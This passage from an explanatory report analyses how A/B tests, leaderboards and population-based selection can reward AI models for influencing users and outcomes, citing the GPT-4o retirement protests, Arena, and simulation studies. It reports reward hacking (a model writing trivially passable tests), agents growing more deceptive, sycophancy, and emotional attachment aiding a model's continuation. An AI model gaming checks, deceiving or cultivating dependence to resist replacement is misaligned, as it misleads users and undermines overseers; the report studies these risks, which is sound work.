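Users can also influence selection by protesting against a model's removal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The next day, after many complaints, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. He added that OpenAI "will watch usage to determine how long to support it" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). By August 12, all paying users could select GPT-4o again.

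Many protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, about 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Most posts fitted none of the study's ten categories. All 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so the percentages describe a vocal group and not ChatGPT's users in general. Posts written for an audience may also exaggerate grief. Many complaints were about losing the choice of model, which people could resent without being attached to any model.

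Researchers disagree about how much of the protest came from attachment to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats it as grief at the loss of a companion, not a rational judgement about lost abilities. It also relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users valued the relationship but also questioned whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, so some of the loyalty may have come from familiarity rather than anything distinctive in its replies.

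Altman linked the decision to users' attachment in remarks quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He said that people's attachment to particular AI models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models users depended on in their workflows had been a mistake. His remarks are good evidence that attachment and dependence helped to keep a model in service, but weaker evidence about how the attachment arose, because nobody had randomly assigned these users to GPT-4o or another model.

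OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, about six months after its return. One reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among paying users if it is a share of all users, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Some business customers kept access inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 also give limited usage as the reason for retiring two more models, o3 and GPT-4.5.

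OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which brought improvements to personality and more ways to adjust how ChatGPT responds, including its warmth. Selection can therefore pass on a trait even after the model that had it is replaced, if developers copy what users missed. This example does not show that later models inherited GPT-4o's sycophancy, because warmth may be a real benefit to users and OpenAI largely let them choose how much they wanted.

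The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after the model's retirement. In October, the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, which would let people run the model without the company. OpenAI was about to withdraw the earliest version still available to outside developers, on October 23. A month later, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported similar dismay over the retirement of a newer model among users who considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

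### Selection by strangers' votes

Developers can also compare candidates on a public site before releasing any of them. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. Because each comparison is brief and anonymous, voters have little opportunity to form a habit or become attached to a model, but a candidate can still win by pleasing them without being more useful.

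*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that some companies could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

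Picking the highest score among many variants can reward luck as well as quality. To measure this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average through luck alone, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. The researchers then submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a 38-point gap that is harder to attribute to luck.

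The paper also simulated the advantage of testing more variants, but its text gives inconsistent results. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that the gain depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by only about 11 points, and this advantage disappeared as new votes came in.

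*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, separates luck from real differences between variants. If several variants are equally good, the winner's score starts too high and falls as new votes arrive, but if people really prefer some variants more often, the winner keeps its lead. Arena sees no problem with this because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences.

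For outcome influence, the worry is selection on real differences in preference, which Arena defends. Such selection can make models more flattering if flattery is one of the things voters prefer. Choosing a variant that scored well by luck does not make models more flattering on average, because luck is unrelated to how a model behaves.

Llama 4 shows what voters may reward besides correct answers. Meta entered an experimental version, and in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". After Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Because Meta had customised this version, the case does not show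 how much private testing contributed. The answers were also not necessarily less useful, since some voters may have found the extra detail helpful.

Private tests can also supply training data. Singh and colleagues found that running three variants instead of one raised the share of Arena's prompts that they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result might not carry over to human votes. If it does, a company that tests many candidates benefits both from choosing among them and from training the next ones on what voters ask.

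Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets any company privately test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, as capacity allows. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant and gives the company the results privately. If the company then releases a variant, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If a model appears on Arena before its public release, the company must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the variant suited a taste shared by old and new voters.

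## How the design of the test decides whether influence is credited

The crowdfunding model that predicted 90% won because it and its rival were tested on separate campaigns. When backers believed its prediction, only its own campaigns succeeded more often, so its rival's score did not improve. A live test rewards influence only if the influence improves a candidate's own score more than its rivals' scores, and that depends largely on how developers set up the test.

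### Separate and shared outcomes

Many outcomes concern one person, such as whether a user returns tomorrow or a patient recovers. These outcomes can depend on the model that served that person, but rarely on the model that served someone else. If developers randomly assign people to candidate models, nearly all the benefit of a model's influence therefore goes to that model's own score. An election result or a market price is different because it is the same for every model in the test.

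Suppose models A and B both forecast the same series of public votes, each of which has a 60% chance of passing. As before, A predicts 60%, B predicts 90%, and people who believe B make the event more likely. If p is the chance after this influence, the average Brier scores are

A: 0.36 − 0.2p

B: 0.81 − 0.8p

B therefore wins only if 0.6p is more than 0.45, which requires p to be above 75%, halfway between the two forecasts. With separate campaigns, the threshold was only 71.25%. It is higher here because B's push also improves A's score, though only a quarter as much as B's own. Both thresholds apply to average scores over many votes. On any single vote, B beats A whenever the measure passes, so one election is a poor basis for choosing a model.

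Suppose a model C also predicts 90%, but nobody believes it. If each model were scored on its own events, C would score 0.33 and lose badly to B, which would score 0.09. On shared events, B and C always get the same score, because they made the same forecast about the same outcome. Scoring on shared events therefore rewards forecasts that lie in the direction events are being pushed, whoever is pushing them, but it doesn't reward persuasiveness itself. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues tested, uses a similar idea. It moves learners between groups of users, so that a learner does not keep the benefit of having changed its users.

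### The share of the audience

B's influence on a public vote also depends on how many people see its forecast. If the push is proportional to B's share of the audience, the scores are:

| B's share of the audience | Chance of passing | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 61.5% | 0.237 | 0.318 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.09 |

B only ties when half the audience uses it. In an early test with 5% of the audience, it loses clearly, although it would win if everyone used it. Its influence still narrows the gap slightly in that test, from 0.09 to 0.081, which could matter between closely matched candidates.

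The economist Oskar Morgenstern noted in 1928 that a monopoly forecast affects events differently from one of several competing forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect this to performative power, the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that a firm could cause with the actions available to it. In the simple market model of *Performative Power* (2022), this power falls when users can turn to competitors or other options.

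Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also multiply the effect per person by the share of people reached, so a firm needs both to be large to have much power over the outcome. In experiments, moving the top search result down cut its clicks by as much as 66%. Suppose that 80% of a site's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two positions, and that the effect is a fifth smaller than 66% because it is weaker for the second position. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's search traffic.

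However, influence is not always proportional to audience size. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a navigation company that tries out a new model on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. A forecast of a traffic jam may come true when few drivers see it but prove false when everyone does, because many then change route. They suggest measuring the share of drivers in the test who change route to estimate how many would do so after release.

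Prices raise a similar problem. If an assistant persuades freelancers to take on more work, the extra supply lowers the going rate, which hurts freelancers in every arm. In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, Munro, Wager and Xu (2021) analysed markets like this, including a simulated freelance market. They proved that an ordinary randomised test can recover the direct effect of a change, meaning the difference it makes to people at a given price. The test misses the indirect effect through the price, because both arms face the same one. To estimate the indirect effect too, they propose making small random changes to individual buyers' and sellers' fees and measuring how supply and demand respond. Without such a step, the assistant could win the test by helping its own users earn more than those in the other arm, even if a full release would leave all freelancers worse off.

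### Comparing whole deployments

A company can avoid dividing the audience by giving everyone model A for one period and model B for the next. In the voting example, B reaches the whole audience and scores 0.09, against 0.24 for A. This design fully credits influence on shared outcomes, but it also credits B with the effects of anything else that changed between the periods. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, give the example of umbrella sales, which rise in the rainy season whichever algorithm recommends the umbrellas.

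A switchback test alternates between the candidates several times, which spreads such changes across them. But effects can carry over from one period to the next. A customer may see a product under one algorithm and buy it after the switch to the other, so the purchase is credited to the wrong algorithm. The more slowly a candidate's influence takes effect, the more of it is credited to the other candidate.

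A test that assigns whole countries or groups of similar users to each candidate can capture an effect on local prices or on what people within a country recommend to each other, but effects that cross borders still reach the other arm.

### How long the test lasts

A model can get credit only for effects that appear before the test ends. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said a typical test lasts between three days and three months. The paper also reports that on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily use.

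If such an effect approaches its final size exponentially, it has reached only 28% of that size after two weeks. At that point, a candidate that would eventually raise daily use by 3% shows a gain of about 0.8% and loses to a candidate that raises it by 1% immediately. Short tests therefore favour influence that works quickly, such as a headline that prompts a click. Longer tests give more credit to habits, whether people form them because the product is useful or because they have become dependent on it.

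A longer test can also reverse the result. Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, which mainly let through more clickbait and pages built to carry ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. In both cases, a short test would have favoured content that users eventually tired of.

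Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare. An analysis of 200 tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. That is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but two months may be too short to reveal dependence on a chatbot. Tests that platforms run longer are also a biased sample, because teams usually end tests with very large effects early. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

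A test can also misjudge slow effects by counting only the users who remain. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that clicks per active user can rise while total engagement falls. Suppose an arm has 800 users who click 11 times a day and 200 who click 6 times, an average of 10. If a candidate drives away the 200 lighter users, the average among active users rises to 11, although nobody clicks more and total clicks fall by 12%. Dividing total clicks by the number of users originally assigned to the arm removes the reward for driving people away.

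### When candidates learn from each other's users

Interference occurs when one arm's candidate affects the results measured in another arm. A shared price can cause it, and so can shared training data. During a test, many recommender systems keep training on a single log of all users' actions. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes a video platform that ranks videos by how likely a user is to finish them and how long the user is likely to watch. A candidate that gives more weight to watch time will show more long videos. The resulting data enter the shared log and change the predictions both candidates use.

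*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in a test on a large recommender system. The test randomly assigned whole countries to either the old algorithm or a new one that gave more prominence to recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those whose users had more content in common with the countries using the new one engaged more with recent content, probably because the old algorithm learned from users of the new one which new items were appealing. The researchers caution that this part of their work compares countries before and during the test and does not rigorously prove the cause.

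Sharing data can even make the wrong candidate win. An algorithm has to explore by showing unfamiliar items to find out whether people like them, and it loses some clicks by doing so. A greedy algorithm always shows the item with the best record so far, so it can get stuck on a mediocre one. Li and colleagues proved that when a greedy algorithm runs alone, its total losses keep growing in proportion to time, but when it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm, they stay below a fixed limit. The exploring algorithm loses clicks gathering that data, so it looks worse. If the company then releases the greedy algorithm to everyone, exploration stops and performance drops. If the weaker candidate's flaw is that it explores too much, the better one still wins. For teams that release a winner gradually, the researchers suggest checking whether overall results get worse as more users move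 to it. If they do, the wrong candidate probably won.

The same mechanism could work against a candidate that introduces users to new interests, because a rival candidate can learn those interests from the log and benefit from them without having to create them.

Training each candidate only on data from its own arm reduces the bias from a shared log but creates other errors. In Si's simulations, each with 1.28 million users, the shared log biased the estimated effect on watching time by 0.059 units. Separate logs reduced the bias to 0.008 but made the estimates almost five times as variable. When both arms used identical settings, standard statistical tests on separately trained arms showed a "significant" difference in 60% to 94% of runs, depending on the metric, instead of the expected 5%. The two models had drifted apart by chance, so a developer who relied on those results would often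 favor one of two identical settings.

*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on shared and separate logs in a live system that bids for advertising space. The researchers first let a reference model serve all the traffic for two days, so that it trained only on data it had generated itself. They then compared it with versions trained on shared or separate logs, giving each version 20% of the traffic for three days. The reference model's average cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, against 9.73 with shared logs and 10.74 with separate logs. A version that discarded auctions in which the old model had bid higher came closest to the reference, at 20.02. The experiment covered one advertiser and its margins of error were wide (about 13 to 32 for the reference model), so the differences may be partly due to chance.

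Separating the content that each arm can show also has a drawback. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on a short-video platform in which every arm used the same recommendation policy. They kept the share of viewers at 10% and cut the share of creators whose videos those viewers could see from 70% to 10%. Time spent on new content from unfamiliar creators fell by 12.3%, although the effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large. Such a loss can change which candidate wins if it is larger in one arm than in the other. For example, a candidate that is good at finding obscure videos may lose more than one that shows everybody the same hits.

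### A world adapted to the old model

A new model usually serves a small share of users during a test, while the old model still shapes what everyone else sees and what creators produce. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, argue that this tends to favour the old model. A video the new model promotes may reach too few people to go viral, a multiplayer game may lack players, and creators have little reason to change their work for a small test.

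Zheng and Zhao give two examples from the gaming platform Roblox, where they work. A new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before either of its two launches, but analyses after both launches found improvements. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format. Changes to the ranking algorithm showed small gains in tests and larger ones after release. The paper gives no figures for these gains, and an analysis after a launch can also reflect unrelated changes, so the examples are at most suggestive.

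If the argument is right, small tests give little credit for influence that depends on wide adoption. An AI model that could change what a whole community writes or buys might gain almost nothing from this ability in a 1% test, but have a large effect once released. Zheng and Zhao recommend raising the new candidate's share to half of all users before deciding, to see whether its measured effect grows.

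### Losses outside the test

Influence can also do damage that the test doesn't measure. For example, a chatbot that keeps people talking might draw them away from the same company's search engine. A test that measures only chatbot use would record the extra conversations but not the lost searches.

In *Seesaw Experimentation*, Li, Luo and Zhang (2024) model a company that cares about two measures of performance but looks at only one in each test, whichever has priority at the time. The company adopts every change that improves the tested measure, but its total performance can still decline because each change may harm the other measure more than it improves the tested one.

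Suppose the average proposed change lowers each measure by 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that its effects on the two measures are unrelated. About 16% of changes pass the test. They raise the tested measure by 0.53 points on average but lower the other by 1 point, so the company loses 0.47 points with each success. In general, the paper shows that decline is certain if the correlation between the two effects is below

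2αM(α) − 1

Here α is the average harm divided by the standard deviation, and M(α) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds α, divided by the height of the normal curve at α. With α = 1, as in the example, the correlation limit is 0.31. The company can therefore decline even if changes that help one measure tend to be better than average for the other.

The paper proposes requiring a minimum gain. In the example, the best minimum is 1 point, which only about 2% of changes reach, and each of those adds 0.37 points overall. The result depends heavily on the assumption that proposed changes do harm on average. If the average effect on both measures were zero, the model would predict no decline at any correlation. The paper has no data on how often real companies meet its conditions.

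### What each design credits

The table assumes that the metric responds to the influence in question. Real tests often combine several of these designs.

| Design | Credits | Partly credits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test, separate users | Quick changes in users' own behaviour | Habits and dependence that take months to form | Effects on prices and other outcomes that all arms share |
| Long test, separate users | Quick and slow changes in users' own behaviour | Effects still growing when the test ends | Effects on prices and other outcomes that all arms share |
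| All candidates forecast the same events | None in full | Pushes towards a candidate's own forecast, more so with a larger audience | Differences in persuasiveness between candidates with the same forecast |
| Arms with shared training data | Immediate effects on a candidate's own users | New tastes that rivals can also learn from | Improvements that reach all arms equally |
| Arms with separate data and content | Effects that a candidate's own data reinforce | Effects that need a lot of data or a wide choice of content | Effects that need most people to use the candidate |
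| Whole countries in each arm | Effects within a country, including on local prices | Effects that spread to some other countries | Effects on world markets |
| Whole deployments, before and after | Effects on individuals and on shared outcomes, mixed with unrelated changes over time | Slow effects that continue under the next model | Effects that appear only after the comparison ends |

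## What repeated selection did in controlled experiments

A single A/B test can credit a model for its influence, but it is hard to tell from a company's records whether influence builds up over many rounds, because nobody can rerun the same years without the selection. Simulations allow that comparison. Krueger and colleagues trained small models in three artificial settings, with and without an outer loop of selection, to find out when a learner exploits auto-induced distributional shift. This is their term for a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making drivers brake.

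### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

The researchers distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance would explain. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

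A learner may not act on an incentive that has been revealed to it. For example, an outer loop may reveal the incentive to drive unpredictable users away, but a recommender may never learn which articles would do so. So even if a recommender doesn't influence its users, the incentive may not be hidden from it. The researchers therefore built two tasks, which they call unit tests, that are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. A learner fails if it improves its score through influence.

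### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of the experiments was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. It works as follows:

1. Train a population of learners in parallel, each with its own weights and its own settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step).
2. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, measure how well each learner performs.
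3. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including both weights and settings.
4. Change the settings slightly at random, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, and go back to training.

The score in step 2 can differ from the training loss. The method works well for its intended purpose. On 3D game levels, a population of 40 learners reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 learners with randomly chosen settings and no copying. Populations of 10 or fewer gave more erratic results.

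Copying weights makes this a stronger form of selection than tuning settings alone, because the copies directly inherit whatever behaviour helped a learner win.

### A prediction test and a prisoner's dilemma

In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner's guess for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error one step later. If that variance is larger than 0.25, the bad guess lowers the total error over time. Gradient descent doesn't push the learner toward this guess, because the gradient at each step covers only the current error.

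The other unit test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. The reinforcement learning used to train the learners counted only the current reward, so they should have learned to defect.

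Without the outer loop, learners almost always passed the prisoner's dilemma test by defecting, and they passed the prediction test too. With population-based training, learners in large populations often failed both tests. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma and found that selection produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval between rounds of selection was short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for selection to copy. A short interval lets selection act more often before training moves the learners back towards defection.

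Cooperation would be harmless in many settings, but in this test it stands for any behaviour that sacrifices the current score to make the future easier. The developer had tried to rule out such behaviour by rewarding only the current score.

### Why selection can reward influence after a single step

Learners sometimes cooperated even when selection took place after every step and was based only on the latest reward. This is surprising because the benefit of cooperating comes one step later. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so its latest reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation when it is compared with other learners.

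They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. There is no training between rounds, and selection copies the best learner over the worst:

| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 1 over 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies 2 over 1 |
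| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over 2 |

The paper follows the first two rounds and concludes that the two defectors keep replacing each other. Under the stated rules, defection does even worse, because each defector gains once, at the expense of its own earlier cooperation, and everyone is cooperating again by round 6.

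Two control experiments separated this effect from a simpler one, in which the outer loop may look further ahead than the inner loop. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step. They then removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each move's value and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. The learner counted only immediate rewards, yet it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Whenever defecting had the higher estimate, the learner repeated it, so most defections followed other defections and the estimated value of defecting fell. The learner cooperated only from a specially chosen starting point and otherwise always defected.

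The correlation matters for live tests because users often stay with the same candidate throughout. Suppose a team scores each candidate only on today's forecasts or today's return rate. A candidate that made its users more predictable or more dependent last week still benefits, because it is serving those same users today. Shortening the period a metric covers does not remove the reward for influence if users stay with the same candidate.

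### The simulated news recommender

The third experiment had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation drew a user, with loyal types more likely to appear, and the recommender chose which type of article to put at the top. The user then clicked on an article according to their interests. Showing an article always increased that user type's interest in the topic, and the more the article interested them, the more loyal they became.

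The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders that started with identical simulated audiences. Every 10 steps, they replaced the weights of the least accurate recommenders with copies of the weights of the most accurate. They did not change the settings, so any effect of selection came from copying weights.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single user type within a few hundred steps. These changes would have occurred to some extent under any recommender because the researchers built them into the simulation. The experiment can show that selection amplifies an influence, but not how easily real readers change.

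Some of the faster change could follow from better recommendations, which interest users more and so make them more loyal. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more change in both the audience and its interests above 60% accuracy, but with less change below 60%. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. Timing may also contribute, because recommenders under selection reach a given accuracy earlier, when their audiences have had less time to change.

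The results also depended on the simulation's settings. The pattern held as long as the user types began about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. In the main experiment, the rate for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests. The researchers conjecture that if interests change too quickly, recommenders have trouble tracking them and selection has less opportunity to reward influence.

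### Why context swapping worked only in the simple tests

Context swapping moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, to keep it from benefiting from its own influence. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to an earlier copy before the next selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up half a point, but the one point it creates now goes to the learner that takes its place.

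Swapping brought failures in both unit tests down to nearly the level without selection. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from cooperating most of the time in any run.

In the news recommender, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the audience changed under selection. Without selection, it mainly made learning harder. The researchers consider swapping unsuited to this setting because the simulated audiences diverge, and a recommender that suits one may be wrong for the next. Real groups of users could diverge in the same way, so a company that rotated them between candidates could not assume that the unit-test results would hold for its users.

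*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) studies another remedy in the same simulated recommender. Its training objective gives a model no credit for gains from changing users' preferences. This removes the inner loop's incentive to change them, but an outer loop that selects on total accuracy would still credit those gains.

### Bayesian learning can reinforce a prophecy too

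A predictor can favour self-fulfilling predictions even without separate candidates. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (John Maxwell, 2019), an online essay, argued that a hypothetical all-purpose forecasting machine would not look for self-fulfilling predictions by default, because it would treat itself like any other object in its data. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden agreed that this holds for training on a fixed set of past outcomes. But Finnveden argued that if the machine makes live predictions and training scores them on what happens next, an algorithm that tries random changes and keeps what works would end up with self-fulfilling predictions. Maxwell replied that he had been thinking of training on fixed data.

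Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, gave a mathematical example. A machine repeatedly predicts either A or B. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine doesn't know this. It assumes that A has some fixed probability, updates its estimate by Bayes' rule after each outcome, and predicts A or B at random in proportion to its current belief. If it predicts B with frequency f, then B happens with frequency

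f + 0.01(1 − f)

This is always slightly more than f, so the evidence for B keeps exceeding the machine's belief in B. Kosoy concludes that the machine will eventually predict B every time. The machine gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the data, and its own predictions help produce that data. No step compares predictions by how much influence they have.

The example proves where the process ends, but the reinforcement can be extremely weak. Each new outcome changes the machine's belief less than the last, because it is weighed against all the earlier ones. With a standard prior (a beta distribution), the average chance of predicting A falls in proportion to n to the power of −0.01, where n is roughly the number of outcomes so far. For that chance to halve, n must grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If predicting A made A happen only half the time, the exponent would be −0.5, and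 the chance would halve each time n quadrupled. The strength of the reinforcement therefore depends on how much more reliably one prediction fulfils itself than the other.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a more ordinary way for self-fulfilling predictions to arise. Operators who keep getting different answers to the same question may keep asking until the machine gives one that stays true after people hear it. Each answer changes the situation along the way. The operators might take the stable answer for the correct one, although other answers could have been just as stable.

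### Selection among language models

No published study seems to have repeated these experiments with language models, but more recent work tests parts of the argument. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) selected among prompts without using any gradient. Their 20 agents all used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, the agents received an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. They earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and in one version they paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by revising the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

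Nobody told the agents about the payments or how they were doing. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the market didn't reward wrong answers. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In a control version that replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but the result makes it unlikely that the rewriting itself caused the drop in accuracy. In a third version, which fined agents for wrong answers and didn't charge for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

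The collapse took only about 50 replacements per run. In 8 of the 10 runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. Selection worked this quickly because short answers and wrong answers were closely linked in the model. Selecting for some other trait could similarly spread outcome influence, if candidates with that trait also tend to influence outcomes. The experiment didn't test this, because an agent's answer cannot change the result of a multiplication.

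In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts by persuading a client, played by GPT-4o, so they could influence the result. After a bidding session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids became more deceptive. But this agent had access to its goal and results, which selection does not require. All the models also made false claims in most sessions before they rewrote their instructions.

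In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied short-sighted training in language models. They asked a model to write tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass, but rewarding each step separately prevented this. However, they found that such multi-step tricks can return if the approval a model receives for a step depends on actual outcomes. Choosing between checkpoints by their live results could reintroduce that dependence on outcomes after training, much as the outer loop did in the prisoner's dilemma.

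Selection may not need a large population to change a language model's abilities. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) trained groups of eight copies of a small model on logic puzzles. With badly chosen settings, independent copies averaged 40.9% late in training. The average was 70.1% when stronger copies could replace weak ones, with no other changes to the settings. With well-chosen settings, independent copies averaged 75.4%, against 77.7% with replacement. The puzzles have fixed answers, so influence could not help a copy win.

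That project also shows how noise limits selection. The researchers compared the copies on 229 puzzles, so a copy with 75% accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. One copy could easily score worse than another by chance, so their method replaces a copy only if it trails the best one by more than a set threshold.

### How far this carries over to product launches

The unit tests show that selection can reverse what training teaches, even though the developer never changes the metric. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in products, because they were designed to make influence easy to find and valuable. Always cooperating earned half a point more per step than always defecting, a third of the range of possible rewards. Few product changes move a live metric nearly that much, so chance differences between arms can more easily hide the benefit of influence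 in live tests.

Launches also involve fewer candidates and fewer rounds of selection than these experiments did. A total of 24 candidates went through A/B tests for the two Copilot models, whereas the news simulation replaced 4 of its 20 recommenders every 10 steps. A company may run thousands of training steps between launches, and the prisoner's dilemma experiment suggests that long intervals weaken selection when training discourages the influential behaviour. Long intervals don't offer this protection if training has no effect on the behaviour or encourages it, as the thumbs-up reward did for GPT-4o.

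Automated selection among prompts resembles the experiments more closely. Software can easily generate many prompts and replace them often, and no training step moves a successful prompt back towards its earlier behaviour. If such a system chose prompts by live accuracy or return rates and kept each user on the same prompt, it would combine the rapid copying in Pilgrim and colleagues' market with the lasting influence in the news recommender.

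## Estimating how much influence a round of selection adds

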